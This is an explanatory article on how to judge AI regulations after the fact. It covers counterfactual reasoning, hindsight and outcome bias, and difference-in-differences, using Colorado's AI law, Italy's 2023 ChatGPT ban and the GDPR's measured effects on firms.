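# How to judge after the fact whether an AI regulatory choice was right

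## What it means for a regulatory choice to have been right

Evaluating AI regulation retrospectively means trying to work out, some time after a government restricted artificial intelligence or declined to, whether it chose well. Governments have already made a fair number of such choices. Italy banned ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, the European Union brought in a general AI law in 2024, and California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill the same year. The tools for judging these choices come mostly from economics, statistics and the psychology of judgment. The central difficulty is that anyone who says a choice helped or hurt is comparing what happened with what would have happened under the other choice. Researchers call this second outcome, which nobody observed, the counterfactual.

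Colorado's 2024 AI law is an example of a regulatory choice said to have caused harm. It was the first comprehensive AI law passed by a US state, and it was aimed at software that discriminates in decisions such as hiring and lending. In February 2026 Palantir, a data-analysis firm and the state's largest public company, announced that it would move its headquarters from Denver to the Miami area. According to Denver7's *Departure of Colorado's largest public company Palantir could mean economic pain*, a company filing that month described the law as "onerous and costly". The Denver Gazette (2026) called the law a "singular blunder". The Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group, estimated that the departure would lead to the loss of 724 jobs and $178 million of economic output in a year. Palantir had only 87 employees in Denver, and the rest of the total consists of estimated knock-on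 losses, such as those at suppliers.

That figure of 724 jobs comes from comparing a Colorado without Palantir to a Colorado that kept it. Attributing those jobs to the AI law requires a different comparison, between what Palantir did and what it would have done had the law never passed. There is little evidence about the latter. Denver7 also mentions protests against the company and vandalism outside its office, and the institute's director told The Denver Gazette that a proposed graduated income tax, along with the AI law, was a drag on the state's competitiveness.

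Some commentators make the opposite claim about Britain, which has no general AI law. May (2026), in *The EU has regulated itself out of the AI race*, wrote that thanks to Brexit the country "was spared" Europe's safety-first approach. Munchau (2026), in *Rejoining the EU would throttle Britain's AI industry*, wrote that British AI companies raised €12.6 billion in the first half of 2026, more than those of the whole EU. Beliefs like this affect policy. City AM reported in *Starmer's Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation* (2026) that ministers had for months resisted aligning with the EU's AI rules. But the claim depends on how much British companies would have raised under those rules, which nobody knows. It might have been €5 billion or €12 billion, or even €14 billion if a shared rulebook had made it easier to sell across the continent.

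### Three questions in one word

People who argue over whether Colorado or Britain was "right" are often arguing about different things.

One question is whether the rule caused the outcome. That question has a factual answer, even when we can't find it. For example, Palantir either would have stayed in Colorado without the law or would have left anyway.

Another question is whether the total outcome was better. Suppose the law really did reduce employment in Colorado by 724 jobs. It also imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. If that duty had kept thousands of people from being unfairly refused a job or a loan, someone would have to decide how many prevented refusals justify the loss of one job. They would also have to decide whose jobs count, since some of those jobs would have gone to Florida. Two people could accept every number and still disagree. Carvão, Adler and colleagues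 (2026) argue in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that value-neutral policy analysis is impossible, because every framework contains choices about what to measure and how to weigh it. That seems correct for the total outcome, but what the law caused is still a factual question.

The remaining question is whether the choice was reasonable given what people knew when they made it. This is an ex ante judgment, whereas an ex post judgment is based on what happened later.

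The answers can differ. Suppose a legislature passes a rule that does drive out a large employer but protects people so well that the state is better off overall. If the legislature had no good reason at the time to expect the protection to work, it was lucky. Calling the choice simply "right" hides that luck, and anyone who used the same reasoning elsewhere would repeat the legislature's mistake.

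### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Ex ante judgments are also hard because the person judging already knows how things turned out. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as having been more likely than it looked beforehand. The classic experiment is in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975).

Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the passage. Others also read a sentence saying how the war had ended. Depending on the group, the sentence reported a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. All the students then used the passage to estimate how probable each of the four endings had been. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while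 those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False endings also raised estimates. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that result 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who read no ending. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four different events, which produced 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who read an ending rated it more probable than those who read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

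The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won found the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" highly relevant, while those who believed the British had lost found it rather irrelevant. In two further experiments, people overestimated how much they would have known without being told the ending, and how much others had known.

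Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success, from 2021 with 890 people, and two failures, one from 2025. But *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, a newer experiment, found average estimates of 60.66% in hindsight and 49.54% in foresight, a gap slightly larger than Fischhoff's average. The bias is probably real, but the 1975 percentages are a poor guide to how strong it will be in any given argument about AI law.

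Outcome bias is a separate error from misremembering the odds. A judge who knows the true odds still rates a decision lower because it ended badly. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students rated this decision twice, far apart in a series of cases, once with a successful operation and once with a death. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. Eight of the students were asked whether outcomes should count in such ratings, and the seven who said no showed the bias anyway. The sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect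 Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the bias again.

Baron and Hershey also used a simple bet, which rules out the possibility that the decision-maker knew something extra, as the physician might have. A man can choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. The gamble is worth $240 on average (0.8 × $300), so he has good reason to take it unless he badly needs the $200. It pays nothing one time in five. Taking it is an equally good choice whether he wins or loses, yet on a scale from −30 to 30 people rated the choice 7.5 after a win and −6.5 after a loss.

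In the same experiment, when the man took the safe $200, the researchers told people what the gamble would have paid. These people rated his caution 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. They knew how the alternative would have turned out, which nobody judging an AI law ever will, and that knowledge also swayed their judgment of the decision.

Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey accept them when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, since a bad result may be a sign of ignored warnings. They also accept them as a way to learn over a series of similar decisions, just as each card drawn from an unfamiliar deck gives some information about the deck. So if AI companies really did leave Colorado because of its law, the next state should raise its estimate of that risk, but their departure wouldn't prove that Colorado's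 legislators were foolish in 2024.

### The number nobody observes

The causal question has an exact form. Let Y be anything measurable, such as AI jobs, investment or wrongful refusals of credit. For a particular place and period,

effect of the rule = Y(with rule) − Y(without rule).

A place either has the rule or lacks it, so we can observe the outcome with the rule or the outcome without it, but never both. For Britain in early 2026, the outcome without the rule was €12.6 billion, and the outcome with it is unknown. Every method for measuring a law's effect estimates the missing outcome, and the measurement is only as good as that estimate.

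Munchau uses the EU as the comparison, since Britain has light rules and much investment while the EU has heavy rules and less. But Britain may have been ahead before the rules differed. City AM's *UK AI sector funding hits record £1bn for 2018* (2019) reported that British AI companies raised $1.3 billion in 2018, almost as much as the rest of Europe combined. Britain was still an EU member then, and the AI Act had not yet been proposed. Other counts differ; *Investments in AI startups rise to USD 4.7 billion in Europe* (2020) puts France slightly ahead in 2019, with $1.3 billion to Britain's $1.2 billion. If the first count is roughly right, though, a good part of Britain's lead predates the rules that are supposed to explain it.

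Difference-in-differences is the standard repair. It sets aside the gap that existed beforehand and compares changes. Researchers take the treated unit (the place under the rule, in a term borrowed from medical trials) and a comparison group of similar places without it, and measure both before and after. Here is an invented example, counting AI job advertisements per month:

| | Before | After | Change |
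|---|---|---|---|
| State with the rule | 1,000 | 1,100 | +100 |
| Comparison states | 800 | 950 | +150 |

The estimated effect is 100 − 150 = −50. Had the state grown like its neighbours, it would have reached 1,150 advertisements instead of 1,100. On these numbers, the governor is correct to say that AI hiring rose under the law, and the law's critics are correct to say that it led to 50 fewer advertisements a month than there would have been without it.

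The critics' figure holds only if the state would otherwise have changed as the comparison group did, an assumption known as parallel trends. No one can check it directly, because it concerns the unobserved term. Researchers can look at earlier years instead. If the state was already adding 50 fewer advertisements a year than its neighbours before anyone proposed the rule, the −50 is just the old pattern continuing and the best estimate of the effect is zero. There is a subtler trap in the arithmetic. The comparison states grew by 150 advertisements, which is also 18.75%. If the state would have matched their percentage growth, it would have reached about 1,188, and the loss is 88 instead of 50. Nothing in the four numbers settles which kind of parallel is the true one. (Where no comparison group looks similar enough, researchers sometimes build one as a weighted average of several places,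 a method called synthetic control.)

The estimate also goes wrong when the rule affects the comparison group, which is called spillover. Suppose the rule's only effect was to move 25 advertisements from the state to its neighbours. Without it, the state would have had 1,125 and its neighbours 925. The true loss to the state is 25, but the calculation still gives 50 because it counts each moved advertisement twice, once as a loss to the state and again as growth next door. For the country as a whole, the effect is zero. A study comparing Colorado with Florida would have this problem with Palantir. Spillover can also hide harm. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, points out that the Act binds providers anywhere whose AI reaches users in the EU. If it slows American firms too, comparing European firms with American ones will understate the harm it does.

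People also change what they do in anticipation of a rule. Suppose employers in the example had already cut back in the "before" period, when the state would otherwise have had 1,040 advertisements. The proper counterfactual is then 1,040 + 150 = 1,190, and the loss is 90. Colorado is an extreme case because its original act never applied. The act was due to apply in February 2026 and was then postponed to 30 June, the date given in Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, which according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) starts in January 2027. Any harm the original did came from people expecting it, and a study that used the official date would have no "after" period to measure. No one can check the Common Sense Institute's forecast that 30,000 tech jobs could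 be lost if the law took effect as first written.

### Chance, and studies too small to see anything

Even with a perfect comparison group, the number of job advertisements goes up and down for reasons unrelated to the law. A few statistical methods allow for this, but each is fairly often misread in reports on regulation.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one found if the rule did nothing. In Fischhoff's experiment, if reading the ending made no difference, each of the 24 comparisons would be as likely to go up as down, and all 24 would go up about once in 17 million tries. The real odds are less extreme, since the comparisons came in fours that shared a baseline group, and Fischhoff reported only that p was below 0.001. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, but that does not mean there is a 95% chance that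 the rule had an effect. A study ruined by spillover can also have a very low p-value, because the p-value doesn't measure whether the comparison group was any good.

A confidence interval is more informative. Suppose the invented estimate of −50 came with a 95% interval from −130 to +30. Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in 95% of studies, provided the assumptions hold. This one includes both zero and a loss of 130 advertisements a month, which would be serious for a state that started with 1,000, so the result doesn't show whether the law was harmless or damaging. A headline reporting that the law had no effect on hiring would misstate that result.

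Statistical power is the chance that a study would detect an effect of a given size if it existed. With an interval that wide, a real loss of 50 would show up as statistically significant only about 23% of the time. Researchers normally aim for 80%, which here would require an interval less than half as wide. High power is hard to achieve in studies of AI laws because there are few such laws, most are recent, and a law covering a whole country provides only one treated unit, no matter how many companies operate there.

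Judging rules by their outcomes is even harder when disasters are rare. Suppose a jurisdiction without AI rules has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and good rules would halve that chance. Ten jurisdictions without rules would still have a 37% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe in any of them. People would then say that rules were unnecessary, even though rules would have halved the risk.

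### What to count

This assumes that someone has measured the right Y. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, distinguishes three levels of measurement. Activity is what the regulator does, such as issuing rules, hiring inspectors and opening investigations. Behaviour is what the regulated firms do in response. Outcome is the change in the problem that the rule was meant to solve. For a law on hiring software, the activity might be forty investigations, the behaviour might be employers testing their software for bias, and the outcome would be fewer applicants turned away unfairly. According to Coglianese, the best indicators nearly always measure outcomes.

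Most scorecards of AI governance measure activity, often only the text of the rules. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores the official policies of seven countries and the EU on matters such as whether they cover serious risks and whether the responsible institutions could carry them out. It states that the scores describe policy on paper and do not estimate enforcement or results. The tool from Carvão and colleagues measures how strongly a proposal emphasises each of five goals, including national security and antitrust, but not how effective the proposal is.

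There are decent reasons to stop at the text of the law. Anyone can read a statute on the day it passes, whereas companies have little reason to publish what they do in response. Counting outcomes requires an agreed definition of harm, several years of data and a counterfactual, and many AI rules are too new to have outcomes. The drawback of looking only at the text is that a country can score well with a strict law that nobody enforces. Measures of company behaviour would reveal that failure and could be ready within a year or two of a law taking effect, so they are probably the best available compromise for now. Their weakness is that employers can test their software every year, file the reports on time and still reject the same people.

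## Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT comes much closer to a clean comparison than Colorado's AI law or Britain's lack of one, because it began almost overnight, applied in one country and ended four weeks later. Several teams of economists have used it to measure how output changes when a government takes an AI tool away. Their estimates range from a halving to a slight rise.

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, discovered a flaw that had exposed users' chat histories and personal information to other users over a nine-hour window. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered the company to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) says OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply and risked a fine of up to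 €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales. The order was formally about data, but OpenAI couldn't run ChatGPT for people in Italy without processing their data, so on 31 March it blocked Italian internet addresses, and people called the result a ban.

The authority based the ban on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It held that nothing in the law justified collecting and storing personal data on a massive scale to train the models behind ChatGPT. Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, wanted the service back quickly and warned that Italy would otherwise have "a gap compared to all other European countries".

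ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had added an age check to keep out children under 13 and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Neither change removed the data OpenAI had already used. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

### A nearly ideal experiment

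To measure how ChatGPT affects workers, a researcher would ideally take it away from a random half of them, but no company or government would agree to that. Comparing users with non-users is a poor substitute, because early users may already have been more skilled or motivated. A natural experiment is an event that does roughly what the researcher would have done, for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied.

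The Italian ban fits that description well. The authority acted over privacy, not because Italian programmers were doing unusually well or badly. It gave no warning, so nobody could prepare, whereas anticipation makes Colorado's law hard to study. Many Italians already used ChatGPT, and they all lost it on the same day while the French and the Spanish kept it. Access was later restored, so researchers can also check whether any change faded after the ban ended, as it should have if the ban caused it.

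The ban is still an imperfect experiment because Italy is the only treated country, so anything else that happened there that April could be mistaken for an effect of the ban. Easter fell on 9 April, which leaves four ordinary working days between the first weekend of the ban and Good Friday. The comparison countries were also somewhat affected, because regulators in France, Spain and Germany announced their own investigations of ChatGPT during the month.

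### Three counts of Italian code

Most of the research looks at programmers because GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, keeps a public, timestamped record of what its users do on open projects. Researchers can use this record to see how much thousands of people in Italy and elsewhere contributed each day.

The earliest study came out within three weeks of the ban's start. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed about 8,200 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They used difference-in-differences to compare the last Monday and Tuesday before the ban with the first Monday and Tuesday under it. They concluded that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered. Discover Magazine's *How Italy's Ban on ChatGPT Revealed That Coders Already Rely On It* repeated this finding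 as evidence that coders' productivity had come to depend on ChatGPT.

The 50% fall applies only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download, and only to users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On a typical day about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban lowered that share in Italy by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. The sample included roughly 960 such users in Italy, so the fall amounts to about 23 missing releases over two days. The margin of error is wide, running from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%.

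Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in three other measures of the same users' activity, or in any measure for users without an organisation. Only one of the eight tests for those two days was therefore significant. If the ban had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of at least one significant result. The tests overlap, so the true odds are different, but one significant result in eight is weak support for a headline about "output".

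A year later, the same two economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. They followed 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison countries and compared four working days before the ban with four during it. Their main measure was whether a user produced any output on a given day, counting code changes, resolved problems and releases together. That measure didn't change significantly overall, but Italians resolved fewer of the problems that users had reported in their projects.

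Surprisingly, less experienced developers, defined as those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, became more productive. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 23%. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing these developers down. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

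That explanation is plausible for the ChatGPT of early 2023, but the result it explains is less certain. After Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for the number of tests they had run, none of the effects on their three main measures of output was significant at the usual 5% level for this group, though the improvement in quality was. They also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis as if the ban had come a week earlier, and found that the acceptance measure for less experienced Italians fell by 0.6 points relative to the other countries. The week of that dip is the "before" week in the main analysis, so part of the 1.2-point improvement under the ban could be a return to normal.

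The third study covers a much longer period. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four weeks during it and four weeks after. It counted new projects, code changes and requests to add code to a project. During the ban, this total fell by 6.4% in Italy relative to the other two countries, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 10%. It returned to its earlier level when ChatGPT became available again. The average Italian developer in the data made about six of these contributions a week, so the loss was one or two per developer over the whole month.

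Bonabi and colleagues infer from this that access to ChatGPT raises productivity by 6.4%. That is reasonable if gaining a tool helps as much as losing it hurts, but people who have built their routines around a tool may do worse without it than they did before it existed. Another headline result, that access increases "knowledge sharing" such as reviewing other people's code by 9.6%, doesn't follow from their data. The 9.6% is the difference between the weeks before the ban and the weeks after it, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. Knowledge sharing didn't change significantly during the ban itself.

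| Study | Comparison countries | Period | Measure | Result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | Austria, France | 2 working days before, 2 during | Chance of a release that day | About 50% lower, for users listing an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days before, 4 during | Chance of any output that day | No clear change overall; about 8% higher for less experienced users |
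| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after | Number of contributions a week | 6.4% lower overall; 15.2% lower for novices |

### Why the answers differ

The gap between the two papers by Kreitmeir and Raschky is easier to understand. Releases are rare events, unlike ordinary output, so they can fall while ordinary output stays the same. The later paper does not test releases separately, so the original finding is still neither confirmed nor refuted. But it should not be quoted as a measure of how much Italian programmers produced. Kreitmeir and Raschky's own project page, Monash University's *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI*, gives only the newer findings.

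The disagreement about beginners is more serious. One team found that beginners did better without ChatGPT, and the other found that they did 15.2% worse. Bonabi and colleagues attribute this to the 2024 paper's short window, arguing that software projects take weeks and a few days can't show the full effect.

That can't be the main reason, because the two teams also disagree about the same few days on the same website. Bonabi and colleagues found an even larger fall, of 8.7%, in the first week of the ban alone. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no fall on the working days of that week. Their main estimate allows for Italy and the other countries already being on different trends, which are hard to estimate from eight days of data. Without that adjustment, they found that Italian users were about 5% more likely to produce something under the ban, and the difference was significant.

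The studies' different definitions of experience don't explain the discrepancy either. Bonabi and colleagues call the newest quarter of accounts "novice" and the middle half "intermediate", while Kreitmeir and Raschky split their users roughly in two. Their less experienced half therefore contains the novices and many of the intermediates. Bonabi and colleagues estimate a 15.2% fall for novices and a statistically insignificant 5% fall for intermediates, which can't combine to produce a rise.

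Differences in what the teams counted may explain more. Suppose a programmer who normally makes forty code changes a day makes twenty a day during the ban. A yes-or-no measure of daily activity would show no change, since she was still active every day. A count would show twenty fewer contributions a day, and a few people like her can outweigh hundreds who make one or two. More beginners could therefore have been active each day while the busiest ones did much less. Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried counts, on a scale that shrinks the largest numbers, and still found a gain for less experienced Italians. The remaining possible explanations are the heaviest users, the choice of Portugal over Austria and Spain, and the adjustment for trends. Running each team's method on the other's data would distinguish between these far better than a fourth sample would.

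The small overall fall found by Bonabi and colleagues seems the more believable of the two results, mainly because eight weeks of earlier data give a much firmer idea of what Italian programmers would have done without the ban. Over those eight weeks, trends in Italy and its comparison countries did not differ significantly. But the weekly figures after the ban began are uneven. The fall was clear in the first week, close to zero in the second and third, and back at about 7% in the fourth, when it was only marginally significant. If programmers were struggling without ChatGPT, it isn't obvious why they would have stopped struggling in the second and third weeks.

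### VPNs, Tor and other ways around the ban

OpenAI blocked Italian IP addresses, which users can easily disguise. A virtual private network (VPN) routes a user's traffic through another country, so a programmer in Milan seems to be in Zurich. Tor, a free network, also hides where its users are. Its "bridges" are unlisted entry points that are harder for websites and firewalls to recognise.

In both of their papers, Kreitmeir and Raschky examined whether Italians used VPNs and Tor, comparing Italy with an estimate based on data from other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs were about 52 points higher than expected on an index with a maximum of 100. Over the week they averaged about 21 points higher. The number of people using Tor bridges rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor connections barely changed. These figures cover the whole population, and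 a search for a VPN doesn't prove that anyone installed one. Still, programmers are probably at least as good as the general public at getting round a block.

Evasion makes the effect of losing ChatGPT look smaller than it is. If a full loss of access would cut output by 10% and a third of users evade the ban without any trouble, a study will find a fall of only about 6.7%. Bonabi and colleagues checked for this by looking at the first week alone, when they assume few people had a VPN yet. But search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, which suggests that many people had one within the week. The check would work only if people waited a week after searching to install one.

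Evasion also takes time, which pushes the estimate the other way. In 2023 Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the whole two-day drop in releases came from people busy finding a way around the block. If they were right, the drop measures the nuisance of a badly enforced ban and is very weak evidence of how useful ChatGPT was.

This is a flaw if the aim is to measure what ChatGPT does for programmers, which requires removing the effect of evasion from the data. An evaluation of the Italian order should include that effect, because the order caused the evasion. A ban that many people can get around within hours does less harm than one they can't, and presumably protects people less too.

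Programmers could also switch tools, but researchers disagree about which ones were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write in 2024 that two rival chatbots, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had launched in Europe, and Bertomeu and colleagues agree about Bard, which arrived that July. All agree that GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types, kept working. Bonabi and colleagues found a fall of 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and 8.5% in projects written in languages it didn't. They treat these as similar, and the difference is within the margin of error, but it is in the direction one would expect if Copilot had reduced the ban's effect.

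### Share prices

Programmers are a small part of an economy. Bertomeu and colleagues tried to cover more of it by studying the stock market. They matched 228 Italian companies with 228 of similar size, profitability and industry elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. They asked whether the companies most exposed to ChatGPT (those in information and in professional, scientific and technical services) did worse in Italy during the ban.

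Exposed companies in Italy did about 4% worse than other Italian companies during the four weeks studied, while exposed companies outside Italy did 4.7% better than other companies there. The difference is 8.7%, but this doesn't mean that exposed Italian companies lost that much of their value, because more than half of it comes from good news elsewhere that they didn't share. Small and young companies also fared worse than large and old ones. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction, perhaps because large companies gained from their smaller rivals' trouble or because most investors didn't think the ban mattered.

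The effect is implausibly large as a measure of lost work. A company worth fifteen times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month, and losing a chatbot for a month should cost it far less. The exposed companies also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban damaged investors' confidence in these firms' long-run prospects, given the uncertainty about privacy rules. That would be a real cost, and it would not show up in a count of code. But the data would look the same if something unrelated had happened to a few large Italian companies that spring, since the calculation gives large companies more weight.

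In a placebo test using a day in August 2022 when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's debt, exposed companies didn't fall behind. This makes it less likely that these companies simply react more strongly to any bad news about the country. A more informative test would repeat the analysis for every four-week period over several years, to see how often a 9% gap appears without a ban.

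Their evidence on financial analysts is stronger, because it compares people who follow the same company. During the ban, the chance that a company's Italy-based analysts issued any earnings forecast in a month fell by about 11 percentage points relative to its foreign analysts. The Italian public holiday on 25 April might account for some of that. But a later article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found a larger drop among analysts whose earlier reports scored higher on software that detects AI-written text. Forecasts also became less accurate. The published article focuses on these effects, and its abstract omits the fall in share prices.

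### What a verdict on the ban would need

All of these studies measure the ban's drawbacks, but none measures its effect on privacy, which was the reason for the ban. Researchers could try to measure that effect by counting the Italians who objected to the use of their data, the children the age check turned away, or the personal details ChatGPT revealed before and after the changes.

A difference-in-differences study would have a problem with its comparison group, though. When ChatGPT returned, OpenAI announced more rights "for European users and non-users", not only for Italians. If the ban brought that about, people in France and Portugal gained as much privacy as people in Italy without losing access to ChatGPT, and the study would find no benefit from the ban. In this case the method is good for measuring the costs, which stayed in Italy, but it misses benefits that spread to other countries.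 It's also possible that OpenAI would have made the same changes anyway, especially with three more regulators asking questions. No study of the ban tests whether it changed the company's behaviour in Europe or anywhere else.

A permanent ban would have had different effects. Within a week, most observers expected ChatGPT to come back, so programmers could postpone awkward jobs and employers had little reason to change anything. Under a permanent ban, companies might have bought other tools or moved work abroad. Beginners might have learned more by struggling on their own, or fallen further behind. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italians took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban. This may be a sign of a harm that would grow over time, but the result isn't significant at the 5% level.

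Jeremy Bertomeu, the lead author of the share-price study, told his employer, Washington University in St. Louis, that the data "demonstrate what can go wrong when regulators skip these fundamental steps", meaning cost-benefit analysis and public input. The university publicised the work as "a cautionary tale". Bertomeu may be right that these steps matter, but his data can't show that skipping them led to a bad decision, because they include no estimate of the ban's benefit and show no significant cost to the market as a whole.

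The ban probably caused a small, temporary loss of output among programmers who work on public projects, and it disrupted the work of some financial analysts. Claims that it halved the productivity of Italian coders are wrong. The gap with the rest of Europe that Salvini alleged, if it opened at all, had closed for programmers as a group within weeks of ChatGPT's return. It is unclear whether the privacy gain outweighed these harms, since nobody knows how large the gain was or whether the ban produced it.

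It is easier to discuss whether the order was reasonable at the time. The authority knew about a recent leak and had a serious legal objection to how OpenAI had trained its models. But it could have set a deadline before cutting anyone off. OpenAI needed only four weeks to make the changes that satisfied the authority, and it might have made them just as quickly under the threat of a ban, without anyone in Italy losing access.

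## The GDPR and its measured effects on firms, investment and privacy

The Italian order against ChatGPT was one use of the GDPR, which applies to nearly every organisation that handles information about people in the EU. Economists have studied the law's effects on firms for years, and fewer have studied whether it gave people more privacy.

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began to apply it on 25 May 2018. As Johnson (2023) explains in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, the GDPR defines personal data as anything relating to an individual. That includes online identifiers such as cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser. People in the EU can ask a firm to show them the data it holds on them, correct it, delete it or transfer it to another firm. They can also object to its use, including in automated decisions. A firm needs one of six legal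 grounds to use personal data. The best known is consent, which requires a deliberate act such as ticking an empty box. Firms must also collect no more data than they need and report breaches within 72 hours. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue for a large company, under the same limits that applied to OpenAI in Italy.

The GDPR is the closest precedent among large laws for general AI rules. It covers the whole economy, its fines are big enough to worry the biggest technology companies, and, like the EU's AI Act, it binds foreign firms that serve people in Europe. It has also applied for more than eight years, long enough for researchers to measure some of its effects. One law-journal review, *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, covers 31 empirical studies.

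### Obstacles to a clean measurement

Garrett Johnson, an economist at Boston University who co-wrote several of those studies, describes three problems that run through the research.

The GDPR took effect in 31 countries on the same day, leaving no similar part of Europe as a comparison group. This makes its effects hard to separate from those of anything else that hit the European economy after May 2018. The law also affected firms outside Europe. A Canadian shop that ships to France has to comply, and many international companies found it cheaper to change their practices everywhere. Most researchers compare Europe with the US or other countries anyway and accept some spillover. Others look for differences within Europe. Johnson reports that several studies found larger effects in countries where firms considered the data regulator strict, such as Germany and Sweden, than in lax ones such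 as Bulgaria and Greece. A general European slowdown wouldn't easily produce that pattern, although the strictness rankings come from a 2008 survey.

Compliance was also patchy. In surveys, most firms said they weren't fully compliant when the law began to apply. Regulators complained repeatedly about online advertising but fined nobody in that industry until the end of 2020. By September 2022 they had issued 1,279 publicly known fines, most of them for €10,000 or less. A study using data from 2018 or 2019 therefore measures the effects of a law that many firms weren't fully following, and probably understates both the costs and the benefits of the law as written.

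The third problem, which is less familiar, is that the GDPR changed the data researchers use to study it. Studies of AI rules will have this problem too.

### Visitors who vanish from the records

Suppose a website gets 10,000 visits a week from Europe and counts them with software that needs each visitor's consent. Once the GDPR applies, 12% of visitors refuse. They still read the site and buy things, but the software now records 8,800 visits. On a second website everyone consents, but the owner stops sending marketing emails for fear of a fine, and 1,200 people who would have clicked on them never arrive. The software there also records 8,800 visits. The first site has given some of its visitors more privacy and lost no business. The second has lost 12% of its visits, and the people who still come have no more privacy than before. In general,

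recorded visits = real visits × share of visits recorded,

and a researcher who has only the analytics data sees only the left-hand side.

Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, faced this problem with data from 1,084 firms that used Adobe's analytics software. They compared each firm's European traffic in 2018 with its own traffic in the same weeks of 2017. That avoids spillover, since the GDPR applied to nobody in 2017, but it assumes that 2018 would otherwise have followed the same course. Recorded page views and recorded revenue both fell by about 12%. In an appendix, Goldberg and colleagues tried other comparisons:

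| Comparison | Recorded page views | Recorded revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Same firms in 2017 | −11.7% | −13.3% |
| Same firms in 2017, omitting the four weeks on either side of the deadline | −16.0% | −16.1% |
| Same firms' North American users in 2018 | −8.1% | −5.6% |
| Both 2017 and North America | −5.4% | −13.9% |
| Synthetic control (a weighted mix of 2017 records) | −8.7% | −1.4% |

Every estimate is negative, but the estimates depend heavily on the choice of comparison, especially for revenue. Goldberg and colleagues also ran placebo tests of the synthetic control on groups of 2017 records. Only 0.2% of these tests gave a result as striking as the actual one for page views, but 22.4% did for revenue. They think the North American comparisons give smaller estimates because firms extended their GDPR changes to American users.

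To separate the two parts of the fall, the researchers looked at how visitors had reached each site. Someone who types in a web address isn't responding to marketing, so direct visits should fall mainly because people refuse consent. Visits from emails and display ads should fall for that reason and because firms can target people less well. Johnson said in a Marketing Science Institute interview, *How the GDPR Impacted Firms’ Online Visibility and Revenues* (2021), that email and display traffic fell by something like 20% and direct traffic by 10%. The researchers counted the extra 10 percentage points as a real loss. This loss came to about half a percent of all page views and revenue, because emails and display ads bring in a small share of visits.

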